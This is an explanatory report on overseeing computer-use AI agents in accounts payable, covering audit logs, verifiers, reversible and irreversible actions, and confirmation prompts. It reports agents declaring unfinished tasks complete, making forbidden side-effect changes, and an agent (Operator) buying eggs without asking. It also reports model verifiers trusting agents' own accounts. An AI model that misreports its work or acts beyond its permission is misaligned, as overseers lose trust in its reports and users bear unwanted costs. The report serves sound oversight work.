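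Business customers can get session content through a separate interface, the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces transcripts of whole sessions, including prompts, responses and tool activity, in a test version for Enterprise customers. An administrator has to switch the interface on early because, according to an Anthropic training course, the product captures some records only while the interface is active, and nobody can add the missing ones later.

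OpenAI says that its privacy policy covers the data of individual Plus and Pro subscribers, including screenshots from ChatGPT agent's browser, and that these subscribers control how long it keeps their data in the agent. By default, it does not train models on business customers' data. Its compliance platform gives Enterprise customers logs for legal searches and security monitoring.

Default settings change, and a log is of little use if no one reads it. At the GSA, the responsible employees could never open the bot logs. Before giving an agent access to payments, a company should have someone outside the team try to reconstruct a test payment from the log alone.

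### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would be in that class, but one that pays suppliers probably would not. Under this year's amendment, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

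Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Zhao observes, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a system could comply with a log that does not show whether a manager approved a decision. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. An organisation that relied on Copilot Studio's advanced log to meet this requirement would have to extend the default seven-day retention period.

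Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Logged clicks on "Approve" do not show that any of these requirements were met.

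Rules for particular industries can be stricter about the records themselves. In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep their ledgers for six years. Since May 2023, a broker that keeps them electronically has had to either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which someone could recreate the original. If an agent overwrote a ledger entry through the screen, the broker would have to be able to recover the old entry, but the rule would not require a record of what the agent saw or clicked.

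## Can a reviewer tell from the record whether the task was done correctly?

An agent's report that it has finished a task is poor evidence that the task was done correctly. The agent may press "Save", see a "Saved" message and stop, although the server never stored the change. Or it may save the change to the wrong supplier's record. A good log often contains enough to expose either error, but somebody still has to compare the log with what the user asked for.

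### Finished, according to the agent

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice on copies of seven websites. The second time, they added a fault that a competent user could notice and work around, such as a decoy record or a false success message. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false success message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

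The six agents that read the page as text were wrong 54% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, when they declared a task finished on an altered site. For three agents that saw only screenshots, the range was 65% to 94%. The researchers chose the faults on these sites to trip agents up, so the rates should be lower in ordinary office software. Still, the faults lowered people's success rate by only 10 percentage points on a first attempt at a subset of the tasks, and lowered that of the six text-reading agents by 18 to 28 points.

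False reports of success are also common when nobody has tampered with the software. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examines 125 failed tasks from a system that runs several GUI agents in parallel, and the system reported success in 111 of them (89%). *JarvisGUI* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn every line of a document into a bulleted list but formatted only some of the lines before judging the task complete. According to *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), agents often go through a plausible series of steps but skip the last check, such as opening the exported file. False completion is also the main remaining failure of the agent in *VLAA-GUI* (2026), even though it was designed partly to avoid stopping too early.

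### What "correctly" includes

For the Northgate Paper task, a reviewer has to check whether the supplier's record now holds the new account number, whether someone had authorised that change, and whether the agent changed anything else. A run can pass any two of these checks and fail the third.

Yin and colleagues score required and forbidden changes separately. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent that marks only four fails, and so does one that marks all five plus an unrelated message. In 18% of the failures they classified for the text-reading agents, the agent made all the required changes but also a forbidden one. A verifier that checks only for the requested result would accept all of these.

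Unwanted side effects are particularly hard for models to identify. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested models on long recordings of people working in desktop software, and paired many of the recordings with a slightly different instruction. In one recording, a project update went to the wrong Slack channel, which reached all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

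A reviewer can't tell from the screen or the database whether a change was authorised. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a separate verifier that discards training runs in which the agent passed a "critical point" without the user's approval. In accounts payable, the check can be simpler, because an ordinary program can compare the change with the approval on file.

### CUAAudit: five models and one screenshot

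In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) asked five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, whether GUI agents had completed their tasks. Each model saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, answered "done" or "not done", and gave a probability. The tasks came from three benchmarks: macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and OSWorld, which runs on Linux. Sumyk and Kosovan compared the answers with each benchmark's automatic check. They do not name the agents whose runs the models judged.

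| Model | Accuracy: macOS | Windows | Linux | Brier score: macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% | 0.058 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.141 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.134 |

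The Brier score measures calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match what happened. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for done, 0 for not done). Lower is better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

Agreement between models was moderate. Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.76 on macOS, 0.66 on Windows and 0.71 on Linux. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 between these two commercial models and the three open ones, and from 0.55 to 0.68 among the open ones. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest that disagreement can be a useful sign that the last screenshot doesn't show enough to decide.

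The accuracy figures are less informative than they look, because they don't separate wrongly accepted runs from wrongly rejected ones. If an agent fails 70% of its tasks, a verifier that rejects everything is 70% accurate. The study also used models that are now old, and it did not test for side effects or policy breaches.

If the models' cut-off between "done" and "not done" was 50%, each wrong verdict contributes a squared error of at least 0.25. The 29% of verdicts that GPT-4o got wrong on Windows would then account for at least 0.073 of its calibration score of 0.091. Nearly all of those mistakes would have to be low-confidence verdicts, so a reviewer could find most of them by checking the runs where the model was unsure. That is surprisingly good, and a company should test it on its own runs before relying on it.

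### Four ways to check

A verifier can look at the final screenshot, review the whole recording, check the application's current state, or read the result from a file, database or API.

| Way to check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | An error message, a form still open | Unsaved edits, earlier side effects, anything off the screen |
| Whole recording | The wrong record opened, extra actions, information the agent ignored | A change that never reached the server |
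| Fresh look at the application | An edit that disappears when the page reloads | Hidden fields, changes to records the verifier doesn't open |
| Reading the result back | Unsaved or partial changes, wrong values, extra records | A wrong value that the agent saved properly, a missing approval |

**Whole recording.** *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recommended a park even though a map 18 steps before the end of the run had shown a closer one. The answer read well, and two of three other verifiers accepted the run.

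A recording usually includes the agent's own commentary, which can mislead a verifier. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 1,019 runs, and 27 models then judged the same runs. In two-thirds of their errors, the models accepted an unfinished task. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, so the models were relying heavily on the agent's account of its own work. Removing all the text lowered their accuracy by 7.2 points on average, but removing only the thoughts and keeping the list of actions lowered it by just 1.8 points. It may be worth testing whether a verifier that never sees the agent's reasoning is harder to fool.

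*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which searches the recording more systematically. It generates a list of criteria from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. A separate pass then looks for agent actions that nobody requested.

VeriCUA is a verifier that starts after the agent has stopped. It can take a new screenshot and has read-only access to files and databases. It investigates the agent's claim that the task is complete and never counts that claim as confirmation. In one test, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler verifiers accepted the run, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

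On Android tasks, VeriCUA could reach a verdict on 45% of runs when it used only the screen and 82% when it could also read stored data. It accepted three failed runs in both cases.

In accounts payable, a verifier with a read-only login could fetch Northgate Paper's account number through the accounting software's API. It could also list every supplier record that changed during the run, which would reveal side effects. On a customer's portal with no API, the best available check may be to open the invoice again in a new session or to wait for the customer's confirmation email.

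### How often verifiers are wrong

A false acceptance is a failed run that the verifier passes, and a false rejection is a correct run that it fails. Several papers from 2026 report enough to calculate both:

| Verifier | Test runs | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, final screenshot only | OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| VeriCUA, using Gemini 3 Flash | OSWorld | 13.9% | 28.7% |
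| Claude Opus 4.8, last five screenshots and text | OSReward | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, last five screenshots and text | OSReward, hard cases | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5, searching the recording with tools | AgentHorizon | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, searching the recording with tools | AgentHorizon | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Universal Verifier, using GPT-5.2 | Two sets of web tasks | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |

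Rows are comparable only if they use the same test runs. AgentHorizon consists of near misses that weaker models often got wrong, so its rates should be worse than in everyday use. VeriCUA's false rejections include runs it declined to decide.

VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the benchmark's official check had failed, but about 18 of them turned out to be correct. If those 18 are not counted as errors, VeriCUA's false-acceptance rate would be nearer 5%, though this correction covers only disagreements that could improve its score.

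Switching a verifier to a newer model can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older verifier, false acceptances on their internal test runs fell from 45% to 10%, but false rejections rose from 24% to 44%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for payments, because a person can review a rejected run, while nobody may look again at an accepted one.

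### When the verifier repeats the agent's mistake

Suppose Northgate Paper sent two emails, the second correcting a wrong digit in the first, and the agent copied the number from the first into the accounting software. A verifier that compares the entry with the first email will find a match. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this pattern, in which agent and verifier agree because both rely on the same outdated source. The agents in EnvOS that booked a clinic from an old page would also have passed a check against that page. A verifier is therefore most useful when it checks evidence that the agent did not use.

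If the same model does the task and reviews it, the reviewing copy is likely to misread the same blurred digit or misunderstand the same instruction. It may also be biased in the agent's favor. *GAUGE* (2026) compares a Claude model with a GPT model as judges of agents that served simulated users. The Claude judge gave higher scores overall, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents, on a seven-point scale. The ranking of the agents hardly changed.

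Using a model from another company to check an agent's work is only a limited safeguard. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models from more than 13 families and found that they too often approve failed work, in some cases detecting only half of the failures. This happened even when the agent and the verifier used different models, and majority voting did not fix it. In OSReward, a vote among three top models was only about one point more accurate than the best single model. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that four models asked to find the mistake in failed runs fell into two groups with different biases, so agreement within a group is weak evidence that an answer is right.

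If two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong runs and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4% of wrong runs. If they accept the same wrong runs, adding the second verifier leaves the figure at 20%.

Andrade and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. They had the model describe what a good run should look like before it saw what the agent had done, which improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

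### What gets through in 1,000 runs

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 10% are wrong. The verifier accepts 20% of the wrong runs, which is about the share of false completion reports that VeriCUA failed to reject. Suppose it also rejects 10% of the correct ones:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong runs | 20 | 80 | 100 |
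| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

People go through the 170 rejected runs and repair the 80 that are wrong. The other 20 errors pass, so the share of accepted runs that are wrong is

*20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%*

The company can't see this number because it sees only the bottom row. If people examine only what the verifier rejects, they will never find its mistaken approvals.

Random sampling fills that gap. If an auditor picks 100 of the 830 accepted runs at random, the sample will contain 2.4 errors on average, and there is a 93% chance that it contains at least one. About 18 errors will remain outside the sample. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, and one sample of this size gives only a rough estimate. Two errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, or 2 to 58 of the 830 runs. If the company repeats this every month and finds 29 errors in 1,200 runs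 over a year, the range narrows to roughly 1.6% to 3.5%.

That calculation assumes the agent and the verifier stay the same all year. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that an unchanged verifier's error rate can shift when a new version of the agent produces different kinds of output. After an update, the company should start counting again, and probably take a larger sample at first.

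Finding one error in the sample can also help staff find others. If one customer's portal drops the payment reference without a warning, staff can check all the accepted runs that used that portal for the same error. Large payments are rare enough that a random sample may contain none, so the auditor should check them separately.

Checking a sample of runs is feasible but takes some effort. The reviewers for AgentHorizon spent 212.5 hours on 850 pairings of a recording with an instruction, or 15 minutes each. At that rate, checking a sample of 100 would take 25 hours, and checking all 830 accepted runs would take more than 200.

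Human reviewers make mistakes as well. When three people independently labelled each run for OSReward, any two of them agreed 83.3% of the time, and senior reviewers settled the rest. Rosset and colleagues first had people judge runs on their own, then showed them the Universal Verifier's findings. The reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the software, but it had also pointed out failures they had missed. Auditors should therefore record their own verdict before they see the verifier's. To check a change to a supplier's bank details, they also need the supplier's latest email and the account number now on file, because the recording may contain neither.

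## Which actions can be undone, and how is damage limited when they cannot?

When a reviewer finds a mistake in an agent's work, someone still has to repair it, and some mistakes cannot be repaired. A company should therefore work out before a run which of the agent's steps it could undo.

### Three classes of action

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, sort an agent's actions into three classes:

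- Reversible actions leave nothing behind once someone undoes them through the ordinary interface. Clearing an unsent draft is an example.
- Compensatable actions have a lasting effect outside the agent's computer, but a second action can offset it. After a mistaken notification, for instance, the agent can send a cancellation.
- Irreversible actions permanently change another system or the physical world. Deleting an account archive and completing a financial settlement both belong here.

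The idea of compensation is much older than AI agents. Gray (1981) pointed out in *The Transaction Concept*, a database paper, that good bookkeepers never alter the books. They mark an error and add a new entry that corrects it. A computer system can similarly fix an underpayment with a second transaction that pays the difference, which Gray called a compensating transaction. Gray put "real" actions, such as a cash machine dispensing money, in a separate category because nobody can undo them.

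Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, used compensation to solve a problem with long database jobs. A database normally treats a job as all or nothing and locks the records it uses until the job ends, so a job that takes hours keeps everyone else waiting. A saga splits the job into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which releases its records when it finishes. Each transaction that might need offsetting comes with a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

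*T1, T2, …, Tn*

*T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1*

Either the whole job finishes or, if it fails after step j, the system offsets the completed steps in reverse order.

Compensation doesn't necessarily restore the old state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, a transaction reserves a seat and its compensating transaction subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't write back the earlier number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. For a letter sent by mistake, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest a second letter explaining the problem, and for a printed cheque, a message telling the bank to stop payment. They concede that there may be no way to undo firing a missile.

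An agent can follow the same pattern through a screen, but no database system guarantees that it will finish the compensation. This is difficult even in ordinary software. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues write that many developers can write and test a saga, but "few get it right when the server crashes". arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a reference page for software architects, warns that a compensating action can fail, and that a charge that appeared to time out can go through after its refund. An agent could cause the same problem if it presses "Pay", sees the page hang and cancels the invoice, and the bank then makes the payment a minute later.

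### The supplier payment, step by step

Suppose the agent changes Northgate Paper's bank details, pays invoice 7731 and then emails the supplier a confirmation:

| Step | Class | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's page | No lasting effect | Nothing |
| Type the new account number | Reversible | Clear the field |
| Press "Save" | Reversible until someone uses the new number | The old number, and a login that may enter it |
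| Select the invoice | Reversible | Deselect it |
| Press "Pay" | Reversible while the payment is in a queue, then compensatable at best | Cancel it in the queue; later, get the recipient to return the money |
| Send the confirmation | Compensatable or irreversible, depending on the content | A correction, if that is enough |

Clicking "Save" can be harder to undo than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever acted must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent changes the account number for a payment, a log that contains the old number meets only the first condition. Once a payment has gone to the new account, restoring the old number corrects the record but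 does not recover the money.

Whether a payment can be undone also depends on who received it. An honest supplier that gets the same payment twice can return the extra one or deduct it from the next invoice. A fraudster will do neither, so a payment to one is irreversible once the bank can no longer recover the money.

Waghmare and Sufi are stricter than Yang and colleagues about messages. They count deliberately sending information to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. A company probably needs both views. A second email can correct a wrong payment date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another supplier's bank details to Northgate Paper.

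Some actions are easy to undo only for a limited time. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of actions in mobile apps, gives the examples of a message that the sender can retract for only two minutes and an order that the customer can cancel before it ships but must send back afterwards. If an agent takes several minutes to notice its mistake, the action may by then be harder or impossible to undo.

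### What a snapshot brings back

Companies can run an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state they can save as a snapshot and restore later. Suppose the company takes a snapshot at 10:00, the agent pays Northgate Paper at 10:02 and sends the email at 10:03, and somebody restores the snapshot at 10:30.

Restoring the 10:00 snapshot returns the virtual machine's files, settings and open windows to how they were at that time. It doesn't remove the payment instruction from the bank or the email from Northgate Paper's inbox, because the snapshot didn't include those computers. The accounting records also stay as they are if they are stored on another server.

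Restoring the snapshot can make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to prevent such repeats. Any log stored inside the virtual machine also loses its entries from after 10:00, so the company should keep the log elsewhere.

*PrecogUI* (2026), which describes a GUI agent that can recover from some of its errors, distinguishes three operations that people often call "rollback". The agent can press a button such as "Back" to return to an earlier screen, restart the whole task from a known beginning, or restore a checkpoint in an emulator (a simulated device). None of these is guaranteed to reverse effects outside the device. If the agent presses "Back" after "Pay", it returns to the previous page, but the payment has still gone through.

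The company could instead restore a backup of the accounting database, which would bring back the old account number. It would also erase everything that colleagues had entered since. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with text files that an agent had edited and somebody else had then changed. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work every time.
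- A program that restored the file only if nobody had touched it since left everything alone, including the agent's mistake.
- A program that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

The experiment used four small files that differed only in characters and line endings, so it demonstrates the danger without measuring how often it occurs. If a single bank account field is wrong, correcting that field is better than restoring the database.

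### How TaskVM keeps track of what may change

Yang and colleagues built their three classes into a system called TaskVM. The letters stand for "task virtual machine", but TaskVM cannot return other companies' software to an earlier state. It keeps track of what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. For the Northgate Paper task, its table might look like this:

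```
                             OBSERVED       DESIRED        PRESERVE
Northgate Paper, account     DE75...99      DE02...03
Northgate Paper, address     12 Mill Road                  yes
Invoice 7731                 unpaid         paid
Invoice 7730                 unpaid                        yes
```

The user can edit the desired values and mark facts to preserve. The observed values come from the screen, and editing a desired value doesn't change them. A task counts as complete only under this condition, where ⊨ means "satisfies":

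*Valid(T) ⇔ (observed ⊨ desired) ∧ (observed ⊨ preserved)*

If the agent pays both invoices, the observed state satisfies the first half of the condition but not the second, so the run fails.

A separate verifier checks whether the condition holds using fresh screenshots, without access to the agent's reasoning. It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so a value that was already there does not count as the agent's work.

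The verifier can check that a fact was preserved only if someone has listed it and it appears on the screen. If the agent alters a supplier that nobody listed, the run can still pass. TaskVM also deliberately ignores anything a user couldn't see, such as internal record numbers and accessibility labels. This lets it work with many kinds of software but rules out the stronger check of reading the result back from a database.

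The user can intervene during a run in three ways:

**Pause** stops the agent at the end of its current step.

**Patch** changes one value or the whole goal. Each revision raises a version counter. If the model was still choosing an action under the previous version, TaskVM discards that action before it reaches the application. Actions that TaskVM has already carried out stay in effect.

Before a rollback starts, TaskVM shows a preview of which effects it can undo and which will remain. It then works through the record of completed actions, reversing what it can by clicking and typing and taking compensating actions where it can't. It marks irreversible effects as locked.

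### Did TaskVM work better?

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks in simulated applications. One agent acted directly on screenshots, and the other wrote a plan first.

| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed every check | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Earlier state restored on request | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total running time | 19,960 seconds | 9,010 seconds | 6,695 seconds |

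A lead of three tasks out of 36 could easily be due to chance. The difference in restoration is larger, but the other two agents had no restore function, so they could hardly have done well. TaskVM's failure to restore the earlier state in two of six trials, even in simulated applications, is more informative. In a separate set of 18 harder tasks used during development, its only failure was also a failed rollback, and the researchers have not yet fixed the cause.

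TaskVM took roughly nine minutes per task, about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent's four. That delay may be acceptable for a payment but not for hundreds of routine entries. TaskVM also used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for every role, so the agent and its verifier may make the same mistakes.

The researchers had 37 people, mostly students and researchers, supervise an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. They replayed recorded runs so that the agent behaved identically in both. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat. Eleven participants used rollback a total of 17 times in TaskVM, and two used it a total of four times in chat.

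When participants had to correct the agent, however, they succeeded equally often with each interface, in 18 of 35 scored attempts by the end of the task. More trust without more successful corrections is not clearly an improvement. Oddly, nobody succeeded with both interfaces, though about nine people should have if success with one were unrelated to success with the other. The way the study assigned or scored the tasks may have influenced who succeeded, so the equal totals are weak evidence that the interfaces are equally good.

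Fourteen participants returned to try TaskVM with a live model and their own tasks. They reported a low workload, averaging 15.5 out of 100, but this study had no comparison interface. They had also liked TaskVM more than the other participants did in the first study, rating its workload 24.7 points below that of chat, while those who did not return found almost no difference. Four of the 14 described problems with the agent itself, such as repeated actions and endless retries. Two wanted TaskVM to place checkpoints automatically where failures were likely.

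### Do agents recognise an irreversible step?

A warning about an irreversible action is useful only if the software recognises the action in time. This is hard in a GUI because a click on "Next" and a click on "Confirm delete" both consist of two coordinates. Chen and colleagues point out that a click carries little meaning of its own but can still be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. If a website put "Confirm delete" exactly where "Next" was on the previous three pages, an agent that sends several clicks without checking the screen between them would click it.

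Tools built for agents can at least carry a label. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software, includes labels such as read-only and destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft ratings of 481 tools and found disagreements on 118. These included all 13 tools they had rated as compensatable, because the labels have no such class. Their draft ratings are not a reliable standard either, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help.

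People also disagree about which actions can be undone. In *From Interaction to Impact*, trained annotators classified actions in mobile apps, and the first two annotators agreed on an action's reversibility only 55.5% of the time. There were five categories of reversibility, so some disagreements were presumably about whether undoing an action takes one step or several. But the same two annotators agreed 95% of the time on how serious an action's impact was. A company may therefore find it easier to write rules about serious actions than about irreversible ones.

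*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise risky actions on websites. Annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 sites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, had significant or irreversible consequences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 caught between 24% and 59% of the high-risk actions, depending on the model and the set of test websites. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught more, but its overall accuracy was poor.

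After training on about 2,000 of the labelled actions, a small open model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught 76% of the high-risk ones, up from 20%, but still missed about one in four. On social and entertainment sites, which were not in its training data, it caught about 67%.

The models also raised false alarms. One treated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although such a button may only open the next page. Models also flagged the intermediate steps of a passport application, when only "Submit" would send it. These were 2025 models, and current ones may do much better. Even so, accounts payable has only a few buttons that move money, send messages or delete records, so a company can list them itself and have an ordinary program stop the agent before it clicks one.

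### Drafts, dry runs, delays and limits

Some safeguards work even if neither the agent nor its verifier notices anything wrong.

The simplest safeguard for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a payment or an email, is to have the agent prepare a draft and a person send it. The agent's last step can then be undone, but this protects the company only if the person reads the draft.

An agent should also save its drafts in the application itself, because text left in an open tab can be lost. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into test forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Plain text boxes kept their contents in Chromium and Firefox but came back empty in Safari. Text in an unsaved rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

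In a dry run, the software shows what it would do without doing it. An agent could, for example, list 40 invoices with the account number it would use for each, and someone could compare the list with the suppliers' records. This catches wrong instructions and misread data before they do harm. It doesn't catch facts that change between the dry run and the real one. Many websites offer no preview, so the company may have to practise on a test copy of the software instead.

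Delayed execution holds a finished action for a while before it takes effect. If payments wait in a queue until five o'clock, anyone who notices a mistake at three can still cancel them. The delay only helps if someone checks the queue. Delays are particularly useful after a change of bank details. The accounting software could block payments to a new account for two days while someone phones Northgate Paper on a number already on file. The call would also catch a fraudulent email, which a snapshot or rollback could not.

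Spending limits cap the loss when other safeguards fail. A limit of 5,000 euros per payment would stop the agent from paying invoice 7731, but not from making four payments of 4,600 euros, so the agent should also have a daily limit. The accounting software or the bank should enforce both, because an agent that misreads an invoice may also misread its instructions. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget for compensatable actions, within which the agent can act without asking. Spending limits don't help with actions that involve no payment, such as sending a supplier list to the wrong person.

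### 7,200 records in four hours

GSA's auditors warned that a bot could damage thousands of records before anyone noticed. A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If a program updates 30 records a minute and someone discovers the fault after four hours, it has handled

*30 records per minute × 240 minutes = 7,200 records*

The company can reduce either number. A rate limit of five records a minute would cut the total to 1,200, hourly checks would cut it to 1,800, and doing both would cut it to 300. The company could also stop the program after every 200 records until someone has checked a sample. If the first check finds the fault, the total stays at 200. But a fault that affects 2% of records leaves only about four errors in each 200, and a check of ten records would miss all four about 80% of the time.

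Agents that work through screens are usually slower than this. The agent that fetched breast-examination reports took 207 seconds per case, a speed at which it would handle about 70 cases in four hours. But a company can run many agents at once, and about 100 of them working at that speed would handle 30 cases a minute. The rate limit should therefore apply to all the agents together.

If the fault affects 2% of the 7,200 records, someone has to find the 144 errors. This is much easier if the log contains the old and new value of every field the agent changed. Restoring the old values automatically could overwrite corrections that colleagues have since made. In a small database test, Waghmare and Sufi avoided this by restoring the old value only where the record still held the value the agent had entered.

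## When should the agent ask its user, and how much is an approval worth?

Stopping a wrong payment is much easier than getting the money back, so most agents pause at certain points and ask a person. Products differ in where their agents pause. Someone who lets an agent use the accounting software has agreed to far more than someone who looks at invoice 7731 and approves that one payment.

### Six forms of permission

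| Form | For the Northgate Paper task | What the agent still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an application | "You may use the accounting software" | Everything it does there |
| Approval of a plan | "Change the account, pay invoice 7731, email the supplier" | The clicks, and any value the plan doesn't list |
| Confirmation prompt | "Pay 18,400 euros to DE02...03?" | Every step that triggers no prompt |
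| Watching live | A clerk follows the clicks and can stop the agent | Anything that happens faster than the clerk can react |
| Taking over | The clerk types the password for the bank's website | Everything after the login |
| Standing limit | "Up to 5,000 euros per payment, to accounts already on file" | Any payment within the limit |

When the user takes over to enter a password, the agent never needs to see it, but this does not limit what the agent can do afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, which presents the company's web browser, describes a logged-out mode for tasks that need no account.

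All six forms come from the agent's user. Whether the website's owner has agreed is a separate matter.

### Where current products stop

GitHub Copilot asks the user before it controls an application. According to GitHub, users can choose to always allow an application, and can later review or reset the list of allowed applications. If a user chooses this for accounting software, Copilot therefore doesn't request access again when it moves from reading invoices to paying them. The Copilot app also has a mode in which the agent writes a plan for the user to approve, and one called Autopilot, which GitHub describes as fully autonomous.

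According to Digital Matters' *Claude Computer Use* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's help pages, Claude works in the applications the user allows and asks before it first takes over the full screen in a session. It can keep working after the user leaves, as long as the computer stays awake. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would start in "auto mode" on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This mode replaces the user's approval of each action with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

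OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before "finalizing actions that affect the state of the world", such as buying something or sending an email, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). On sensitive sites, such as email and banking, a "watch mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse bank transfers altogether. In a test of high-stakes financial tasks like these, the agent refused 89% of the time.

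The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser pauses on certain financial sites to make sure the user is watching. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the main defence against malicious web pages seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times.

When Google's model proposes a risky action, it labels the action "require_confirmation". Google says the developer's application must then ask the end user to confirm. Google's documentation gives accepting a cookie banner as an example of a risky action.

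Agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send a question to a chosen reviewer when a value is missing or an instruction has several plausible meanings. Microsoft warns that an agent may not ask every time a person would want it to, so companies should not treat these questions as a fail-safe. It also says the tool is not intended for making financial transactions. Under that rule, the agent could enter invoice 7731 but should leave the "Pay" button to a person.

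An ordinary program can enforce a rule about which applications an agent may open. Most other stopping points depend on a model recognising that it has reached one.

### When the agent doesn't ask

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early web browser agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart, for a total of about $31, without asking him. Fowler had only asked it to find eggs, so it went beyond the task as well as skipping the confirmation. The *Operator System Card* had listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had failed.

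OpenAI's figures don't make clear how much this improved in the following months. The first Operator model asked for confirmation in 90.8% of the test cases where it should have, a later one in 92.1%, and ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, in 91.0%. OpenAI considers the last figure too low because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. ChatGPT agent scored 100% on the cases that involved completing financial transactions, but the system card gives no Operator score for comparison.

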